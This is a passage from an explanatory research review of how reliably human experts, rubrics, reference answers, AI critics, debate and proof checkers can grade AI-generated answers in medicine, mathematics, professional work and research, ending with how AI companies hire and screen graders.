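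HealthBench reports agreement as a macro-F1 score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same method, defines this as the equally weighted average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". An F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it. Someone who marked every criterion "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

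OpenAI's autograder, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 for agreement with the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a score of 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 rows of the data. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 for agreement with one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. The autograder therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves, which is a modest achievement because their own agreement was low.

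Later benchmarks have tried to make the criteria less dependent on individual physicians. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why one criterion matters more than another, and it derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) bases its criteria on Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. Its first version came out before any physician had graded the 52 answers set aside for that purpose, so we don't yet know whether such criteria improve agreement.

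### When the AI diagnoses better than the grader

Physicians in HealthBench judged answers to questions they could mostly have answered themselves. An October 2026 study by Microsoft raises a harder problem for graders, because its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes the format. The doctor or AI system being tested chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, gets the results from a language model, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

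According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and search the web and 22% for those who could not. Reference materials seem to have helped the physicians. The report also cites a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals would give such cases to specialists or teams. On more ordinary emergency cases, the gap between MAI-DxO and physicians was smaller, at 80% against 47%.

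The study measured diagnosis, not grading, but we can use its results to work out what would happen if one of these physicians graded the AI's diagnoses by comparing them with their own. Of 100 AI diagnoses, 83 would be right. Even if the physician's 36 correct diagnoses all fell among those 83, the physician would reject the other 47 right answers along with the 17 wrong ones. Only about a quarter of the rejections would be justified, and the physician's grading would be 53% accurate, compared with 83% for accepting every diagnosis without reading it.

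A grader can sometimes check a diagnosis that they could not have made themselves. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a case from Microsoft's paper in which a patient had spent months falling over, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO identified scurvy, which many doctors would never have considered, as a possible cause based on the patient's gastric bypass and the fact that they rarely ate fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis with a result any doctor could read.

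A doctor could also have found fault with GPT-5's answer without knowing the right one. In MAI-DxO, one AI model plays five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence that doesn't fit the current diagnosis. A human grader can do the same. A diagnosis that explains the weak legs but not the bleeding gums is at best incomplete. The grader does need to know that nerve disorders don't normally make gums bleed, so a general physician could make this check but a source reader probably couldn't.

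Checking an answer is much harder when no test can confirm it. An answer that names the most likely disease implies that every other disease is less likely, so a grader has to think of the serious alternatives to judge it. Omissions are hard to catch for a similar reason, since a grader who doesn't know about a drug interaction won't notice that the AI failed to mention it. Graders who know less than the AI should therefore do best on answers that supply decisive evidence and worst on answers that depend on having considered all the possibilities.

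Good performance in Microsoft's simulation also does not show whether patients would benefit. The journal cases had expected diagnoses to compare against, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish patient outcomes.

### Comparing professional work

Much professional work has no single correct result. For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experts in each occupation then compared unlabeled work by AI systems and by people. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to explain much of the experts' disagreement.

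The researchers scored each expert's preference as 1 for the AI's work, 0 for the person's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a pick for either side count as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8%. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, and ties or a general preference for human work would raise chance agreement further. Corrected for chance, agreement is therefore at most about 0.42.

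Experts agreed most often when judging the weakest AI systems, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's and was usually judged worse. As AI systems improve, experts will probably disagree more often about which piece of work is better.

The experts also had legitimate reasons to differ, because they considered structure, style, format and appearance as well as correctness. Among the systems tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy. A manager who needs slides for a client might rank the two models' work differently from one who needs reliable figures.

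*MKA* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional tasks, used GDPval's measure of agreement but gave its graders much narrower questions. Each criterion covers something definite, such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance or whether a required field is present. Human raters agreed 99.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.996. These raters, at least, must therefore rarely make careless mistakes on checkable facts.

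The contrast suggests that GDPval's experts disagreed mainly on matters of judgement. But narrow criteria still require judgement, because whoever writes them has to decide in advance which facts matter. If that person leaves out something important, all the graders will too.

### Research judged by the people who did it

Research is even harder to grade, because part of the task is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. To get the best-informed graders possible, they had researchers who wrote the original papers review the results as if for a leading conference.

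Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One complained of "bizarre" experimental choices that seemed to have been made after the fact, and of prose so hedged that it hid what the agent had done. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. This reviewer also thought the paper added little to earlier research.

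Some of these grounds are mistakes in reasoning that other researchers could confirm once someone pointed them out, such as concluding that nothing works because a few attempts failed. Others, such as whether a contribution is large enough to publish, depend on the reviewer's standard.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been biased against a different approach. However, AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same criticisms, and the agents' own final reviews still recommended weak rejection. One outside AI tool had recommended accepting early drafts. Each paper had only one human reviewer, so the study can't measure how often such experts would agree.

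Ordinary peer reviewers don't agree very well. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and that kappa was about 0.33. That is close to the HealthBench physicians' 0.36, although committees should be more reliable than individuals.

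Scientists can miss errors even in AI answers about their own work. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten scientists assessed AI answers to questions about papers they had written. Without help, they noticed incorrect and incomplete statements. A list of 20 common kinds of error then appeared to help them find invented details and faulty citations they had overlooked. They also differed in which kinds of error they considered most important.

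### Mistakes or different standards?

When two experts disagree, at least one may have made a mistake, or they may be applying different but defensible standards. Wind and colleagues favour the second explanation for tax law, and OpenAI describes disagreement among HealthBench's physicians as "inherent in the exercise". But disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Having people grade the same answer twice can help separate graders with unusual standards, who should apply them both times, from careless or undecided graders, who may not be consistent. No HealthBench physician graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas point to research on breast biopsies, in which pathologists' agreement dropped to 48% on slides showing atypia, a borderline finding. When pathologists read the same atypia slide again, their two readings agreed only 53% of the time. If people agree with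 themselves barely more often than with others, stable personal standards can't explain much of the disagreement. But biopsy slides are very different from AI answers, and graders may well be more consistent when reading text.

HealthBench's data do allow a partial test, because each physician judged many cases. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians may instead be strict about some criteria and lenient about others. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, it explained about another 8% of the variation, more than half of the 15.8% they had attributed to the criteria themselves. With a kappa of 0.36, disagreement makes up roughly 64% of the variation, so these two kinds of stable standards explain only about a sixth of the disagreement. The rest depends on the particular case and could reflect either inconsistency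 or considered opinions about that case.

The conversations also contributed to the physicians' disagreements. In a separate exercise, OpenAI's physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Unsettled medical question only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

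Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the conversation left out relevant information, but hardly more often when medicine had no settled answer. This suggests that differences of medical opinion did not cause most of the disagreements. Suppose a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age. One physician may imagine a newborn, for whom fever can be an emergency, and another a ten-year-old. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same advice even though they share medical knowledge and standards. Including the child's age in the question would remove that disagreement.

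This result has limits. On an unsettled question, physicians may only have to judge whether the answer acknowledges the uncertainty, which is fairly easy. The three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still disagreed on 13% of the cases where nobody had identified any uncertainty.

Asking graders for their reasons can help, but graders who give the same verdict may still have different reasons for it. For example, two people may both fail an answer when only one has found the error and the other dislikes the wording. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) had two cybersecurity experts and two AI models rate 71 short technical explanations with the same rubric and justify each rating. The experts' justifications varied more than the models', even when the experts gave the same rating. The study was exploratory and included only two experts. It compared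 justifications using a computed measure of similarity in meaning, so some of the variation may just reflect how people write.

A more direct test is to show each grader the other's objection. A grader who simply missed an error will usually then accept it, as the scientists in Martin-Boyle's study seem to have done with the citations. Most of the mathematicians who accepted the calculus proof did not change their minds when shown the objection, which suggests a difference in standards. Graders can also defer to a confident colleague, so a changed verdict is good evidence of a mistake only if the grader can explain what was wrong with the original verdict.

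The benefit of adding members to a panel depends on why they disagree. If the tax evaluators made independent mistakes, the average of seven scores would be closer to the correct score than a typical evaluator's score. If they held different standards, the average would be a compromise between those standards. That compromise would be just as stable, but a panel from another university might reach a different one.

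## Can rubrics, reference answers or AI help replace understanding?

Adding graders to a panel does not remove the mistakes they share, and subject experts are scarce. Many projects therefore give graders a rubric, a reference answer or comments from an AI system to supply part of what an expert knows. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the proof itself. Most of the experiments below on rubrics and reference answers used autograders, so they provide only indirect evidence about human graders. With an autograder, though, researchers can give the same AI model different aids and rerun it on the same answers.

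### What a rubric supplies

An expert who scores a long answer decides what matters, how many points each part is worth and whether the answer gets it right. A rubric settles the first two in advance. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in which contestants must prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. The marking scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three further steps, so a proof that stops after the first of those three steps can get at most three points out of seven.

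A source reader can use this scheme to check whether a proof attempts each step, but they need to understand the mathematics to judge whether the step succeeds or to recognise a good step that the scheme leaves out. For example, the scheme gives full marks on the last step for a complete proof by Rolle's theorem or by Descartes' rule of signs. A proof by Newton's inequalities would be just as valid, but a grader who only matches proofs to the scheme would not find it there.

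Ma and colleagues had five experts with competition experience score 435 AI proofs from 0 to 7 using schemes like this one. An AI model had written the schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be good. The researchers told the experts to treat a scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. When more than one expert scored a proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

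The researchers then gave AI graders different aids and measured how far their scores were from the experts'.

| AI grader | Average error with no aid | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. With the scheme, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than unaided o3. GPT-4o also improved a lot, but was still slightly worse than unaided o3, so a good rubric can make up for some of a grader's lack of ability but not all of it.

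Part of the improvement probably comes from o3 using the same grading schemes as the experts, not from finding errors. o3's scores moved away from the experts' when the researchers gave it a different scheme for the same problem. A shared scheme helps graders agree on how many points a half-finished proof deserves, even if neither understands the proof any better.

Rubrics also give a grader words to look for. The best autograder in the study gave too much credit to some proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme, even though their central claims were false. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a similar problem in handwritten university exams. Of 19 scores that needed adjusting, seven were on two questions where the AI grader gave credit for topic words such as "smooth", "rough" and "map" without checking that the student understood the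 concept. The human grader overrode the AI on five of the seven but changed their own score to match the AI's on the other two. A source reader with a rubric could easily make the same mistake, because spotting the right vocabulary is the part of the task they can do.

### General criteria and expert guidance

A longer list of criteria does not necessarily help. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports written by AI systems, tested which instructions brought five AI graders closest to human experts. The researchers first asked for an overall judgement, then added broad dimensions of quality, then 101 detailed criteria that were the same for every report. Last, they added a subject expert's guidance on what a good report on that topic should contain, written as concrete statements that a grader can check. Two experts rated each of 45 reports for comparison.

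| Instructions to the AI graders | Correlation with the experts | Agreement among the AI graders (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge overall quality | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Plus broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Plus 101 general criteria | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Plus expert guidance on the topic | 0.73 | 0.55 |

With the 101 general criteria, the graders matched the experts about as well as they did with no criteria, and they agreed with one another less. The expert guidance improved both kinds of agreement, though the graders' correlation with the experts was still below the 0.81 between the two experts. With only 45 reports, these differences are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. A grader using a general criterion has to check whether the analysis is sound, but only someone who knows the topic can say what a sound analysis would include. The expert guidance gives graders some of that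 knowledge.

The quality of the guidance depends on the expert who wrote it. DEER's topics come from Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark in which FutureHouse found many faulty chemistry and biology answers. Han and colleagues had experts review the original answers and had a second expert check the guidance, which should have caught some of these faults. Any faults that remained would have misled all five AI graders.

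### Answers the rubric's author did not foresee

A rubric's author has to write it before seeing most of the answers, so it covers only the methods and mistakes the author thought of. Graders who use it can falsely reject a valid method or falsely accept a mistake that the author didn't expect. In the invented case of the woman with high creatinine, a rubric based on the guideline might give one point each for the dose, the frequency and the instruction to take the drug with food. The AI answer that recommends the full dose would get three out of three. If the author had thought of kidney disease, the rubric would have included an item about it, and even a source reader would have caught the error.

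Data from student work give a rough idea of how often this matters. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) examined cases in which an AI grader and a human grader gave different marks for engineering answers. In 13.2% of them, the student had used a valid method that the people who wrote the grading questions had not anticipated. Another 49.1% came from differences in interpretation. In one proof that a signal repeats with period T, the student wrote x(t) = x(t − T) instead of the conventional x(t) = x(t + T). The two equations are equivalent if they hold for all t, but the AI grader marked the student's version as an error. Human graders of calculus answers also disagree especially on borderline or unconventional ones, according to *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026).

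How strictly a grader should follow a rubric may depend on the grader's ability. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to stick to the marking scheme and penalise any deviation, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10. The same instruction reduced the error of two weaker graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 1.34 to 1.23) and o4-mini (from 1.37 to 1.27). If people behave similarly, subject experts should have discretion to credit other methods, while source readers should follow the rubric closely and refer any answer that doesn't fit it.

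### The Open Proof Corpus

A reference answer gives the grader a correct result and one way to reach it. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 AI proofs, mostly of school-level competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Each judge saw the problem, the proof without the name of the AI system, and an official solution if there was one, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and wrote a justification.

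Judges could also decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted, and they could mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. Only qualified judges could grade undergraduate-level problems. For a source reader, the option to decline is probably the most useful part of this procedure, but it works only if graders recognise when they don't understand a proof well enough to grade it, and research on self-judged comprehension suggests they often don't.

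In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Judges marked 43% of the whole collection correct. If they marked the same share of the double-graded proofs correct, kappa was about 0.80, twice the 0.40 for the research problems in IMProofBench. The comparison favors the Open Proof Corpus because its problems are easier and its judges chose between only two verdicts.

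Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the agreement rate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 0.05

This treats mistakes on right and wrong proofs as equally likely. But the team's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors in the proof that one judge had overlooked. Suppose all of them did. Then the disagreements all fall on the 57% of proofs that are wrong, and if q is the chance that a judge passes a wrong proof:

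0.57 × 2q(1 − q) = 0.096, which gives q ≈ 0.09

The false acceptance rate would then be about 9%. It could well be higher, because two judges are likely to miss some of the same subtle errors.

### How much a reference solution helps

The judges had several aids at once, so their results don't show what the reference solutions contributed. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this with AI graders, which judged the same proofs with and without the solution. With the solution, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%. The largest gain was for a small model, from 70.7% to 75.4%, and even that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that seeing the solution does little to help a grader find errors.

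Reference solutions did reduce the AI graders' error in Ma and colleagues' study, where they scored proofs out of seven. Without any aid, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It seems to have had trouble judging how much of the problem a failed proof had solved. A reference solution shows how much of the problem is left to solve, which matters for partial credit but not for deciding whether a proof is correct.

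People might benefit more from seeing a reference solution than these AI graders, since many of the AI graders could have solved some of the problems themselves. A person who sees the solution at least learns which step is hardest and can check it first. That would help with AI proofs, because First Proof's referees often found that they gave too little detail at the hardest step.

A reference solution can also mislead a grader by containing more than the question asks for. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. An automated judge compared the proofs with those in Heath's English translation. The judge reported 29 errors across three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two mathematically trained members of the team reviewed the reported errors and overturned three, all on Propositions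 9.9 and 9.10.

Proposition 9.9 is about sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is the same multiple of the one before. In the version the models received, they had to prove that if the number after 1 is a square, all the later numbers are squares too. Heath's text also includes a proof of the same result for cubes. The judge compared the AI proofs with Heath's text and reported a missing case, although the AI had proved exactly what the statement required. A grader could avoid this mistake without much mathematics by rereading the question before comparing the answer with the reference.

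A proof that takes a different route from the reference is harder to judge, and AI systems often produce such proofs. The automated judge classified about 27% of Claude Opus 4.6's final proofs and 35% of GPT-6 Astra's as valid arguments that really differ from Heath's, but only 7% of Claude Fable 5.1's. For Proposition 5.18, Heath's proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion. The two proofs share no citations, so a source reader has almost nothing to compare. The experts confirmed all 18 different-route proofs they sampled. Because they otherwise reviewed only the reported errors, the study provides little evidence of how many errors the judge missed.

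### AI systems as critics

Unlike a rubric or a reference answer, an AI system can read the particular answer being graded and point to possible mistakes. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in AI-written code. In a study described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in programs, and other contractors reviewed the programs with or without CriticGPT's comments. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

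CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than unaided reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote shorter reviews, but they also noticed that reviewers sometimes didn't know something they needed, such as a particular Python library. Reviewers who had CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those without. They also reported more trivial complaints and more bugs that didn't exist, though fewer than CriticGPT alone.

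A critic can supply knowledge that a grader lacks. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A reader who had never thought of this can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir-old" also starts with "/safedir". Critiques should help source readers most with errors like this, which are hard to notice but easy to verify.

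McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect critiques.

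The Open Proof Corpus used AI help more cautiously. After judges had graded several hundred proofs, the team began showing them summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The team found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts and took this as a sign that the summaries had not biased the judges. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the judges became more accurate.

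### Relying on AI help that is wrong

Leaving out the verdict was probably wise. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with different kinds of AI help. When they saw the AI's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the examples the AI got wrong. Also showing them the AI's confidence did not prevent this. The explanation gives people something to check, but it also makes a wrong verdict more convincing.

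Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who lacked specialist knowledge and knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. In the first study, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate where the AI's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, participants researched the AI's long answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

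Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed either people or the AI working alone. On factual questions, the assisted participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the AI. Some of them had probably done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the AI can correctly answer everything the grader can, and a source reader has little knowledge to add from the start.

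Researchers can measure over-reliance on AI directly by planting errors in its scores. For *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then again with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Because the first round recorded each expert's unaided score, a shift towards a changed score shows that the expert is relying on the AI too much.

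### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the person doesn't have to rely on a single critic for objections. Debate is usually compared with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people correct their judgments about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They ran five experiments with 507 people in total and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser showed no real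 change (51.3% to 48.8%). A weighted vote among several people who had read a debate was right 65.3% of the time.

With two possible answers, guessing would get 50%. The reported percentages suggest that the main debate group had only about 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing, although the improvement itself was statistically significant. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make these participants reliable graders.

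An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. A grader who reads one well-argued AI answer is in much the same position as a person with a single adviser, so an opposing argument may help. However, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

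Many debate experiments are also less relevant to source readers than they seem. McAleese and colleagues note that earlier work mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. In that set-up, debate gives the judge facts, because the debaters can read the story and quote passages that the judge would otherwise never see. A source reader already has the text but can't tell what follows from it, so more quotations may not help. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier research, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

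In a debate about the borrowed minus sign, one side would correctly quote the paper, and the other would reply that the paper calculates a different quantity. The source reader would then know exactly what the dispute was about, but the debate would also have to help them decide whether the two quantities are the same. If the first side insisted that they were, the paper alone might not be enough to settle the question.

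### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof checker such as Lean goes further than the other aids, because it leaves only the formal statement for a person to judge. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people with at least basic experience of Lean received six problems with proofs in ordinary mathematical language and had to write both the statements and the proofs in Lean. Some stated the theorem wrongly and then proved their wrong version correctly.

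Others formalised only part of the question. One problem was to find every whole number x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The answer is every number of the form 5n + 2. One participant proved that all solutions have this form but not that all numbers of this form are solutions. Lean accepts such a proof, since the statement is true. If the remainder were 10, the problem would have no solutions, but Lean would still accept a proof of the same statement, because any claim about every solution is true when there are none.

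Even a trivial problem can be hard to state formally. Another task asked how many ways there are to cover a two-by-three board with two dominoes and two single squares. If the dominoes are interchangeable and so are the single squares, the answer is 11. A formal version that treated the dominoes as distinct would give 22. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version, but it can't show the grader which one was intended.

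AI tools raised the participants' chance of getting both the statement and the proof right by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 50. But the participant who relied most on AI, and who had limited experience with both Lean and mathematics, solved only one problem. Tools have become much better at writing Lean proofs since the experiment took place in mid-2025, but they can still produce a correct proof of the wrong statement, and a person who can't read the statement won't notice.

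Three experienced Lean users from the research team scored the results, with one of them marking each problem. The researchers call this scoring "inherently subjective". Reading a formal statement usually takes far less time than reading a long proof, so experts could check many more results this way. But the reader has to know both Lean and the subject well enough to notice a missing condition or a definition that covers the wrong cases. A source reader could compare the formal statement with the original line by line and still miss either one.

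## How are graders chosen today, and do credentials predict good grading?

Rubrics, critics and proof checkers still need a person who can tell when they have failed. AI companies and researchers must choose that person before grading starts, and they mostly rely on degrees, work history and reputation.

### Who gets hired

AI companies often find graders through data suppliers, firms that recruit people to write and check training material. Scale AI, one of the best known, started with workers who labelled text and images and gradually added contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025). Its younger rival Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and others to train AI, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

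A feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes how Mercor hired a marketing writer, whom it calls Katya. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later she received an offer, which required her to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, an ideal reference answer to each one, and a detailed rubric of what makes an answer good.

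That project ended within days. Mercor then offered Katya work evaluating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. The email asked her to sign and join an induction call 45 minutes later, which left little time to check whether she suited the work. In this account, the screening established her identity and past experience, but not how well she could judge an answer.

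Some projects also review what their specialists submit. OpenAI's Stagecraft project pays 3,000 to 4,000 freelance specialists at least $50 an hour to write simulated tasks from their occupations, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). The supplier, Handshake AI, reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it once. The tasks cover hundreds of occupations, from soil science to commercial flying, so many reviewers are presumably checking work outside their own field.

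Benchmark builders usually need fewer graders and can choose them more carefully. First Proof asked the people who wrote its problems to suggest referees, and the Open Proof Corpus used graders who had done well in mathematics competitions.

A few projects set candidates a qualification task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had candidates rank several AI answers to the same prompt and favoured those who agreed with OpenAI's researchers at least 75% of the time. This tests grading directly, but it measures agreement with the researchers, so a candidate who shares their mistakes will do better than one who notices them.

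### When graders may not skip a question

Even well-chosen graders will get questions outside their subject. Contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini could once skip such questions. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who gets a niche cardiology question. TechCrunch, which had seen internal guidance, reported in December 2024 that Google had withdrawn the option to skip for raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic.

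Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new versions of the rule on skipping tasks. Under the old rule, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new one reads, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they did not know the area. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

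Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. It added that raters give feedback on style and format too. It also said the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters judge only what they understand.

The reply is fair for formatting, since a rater can spot a broken table without knowing cardiology. The rule does little harm if Google uses the notes to exclude those ratings when it measures accuracy. But if Google averages them in with the rest, a wrong answer about heart drugs can score well for being clear and tidy.

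Both rules rely on raters to recognise the limits of their knowledge, which people generally do badly. The old rule required an easier judgement, though, because a rater can see that a question is about cardiology without knowing any medicine. It is much harder for them to tell which parts of the answer they really understand.

Raters elsewhere report similar problems. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Median pay was $15 an hour, less than a third of Stagecraft's minimum.

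A union that campaigns for better conditions for these workers produced this survey with the advocacy group TechEquity, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to respond. The respondents did many kinds of data work, so the percentages may not apply to people who grade technical answers. Still, the complaint about time is plausible and matters for accuracy. The hurried freelancers in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved many wrong answers even with the source in front of them, and a doctorate would not have helped them read it faster.

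### Graders who let an AI do the work

Joseph Cox of 404 Media (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do the work.

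The projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Some contractors review the work of others and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI themselves or to use AI detection tools, which another document describes as unreliable. The same document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. That is sensible, because a subject expert who spots the error immediately will also finish fast.

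Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. One contractor said people use AI "all the time". The report relies on a handful of anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so we can't infer from it how common the practice is or how often reviewers wrongly accuse someone.

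Checking whether graders agree could miss this problem or even reward it, because graders who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes.

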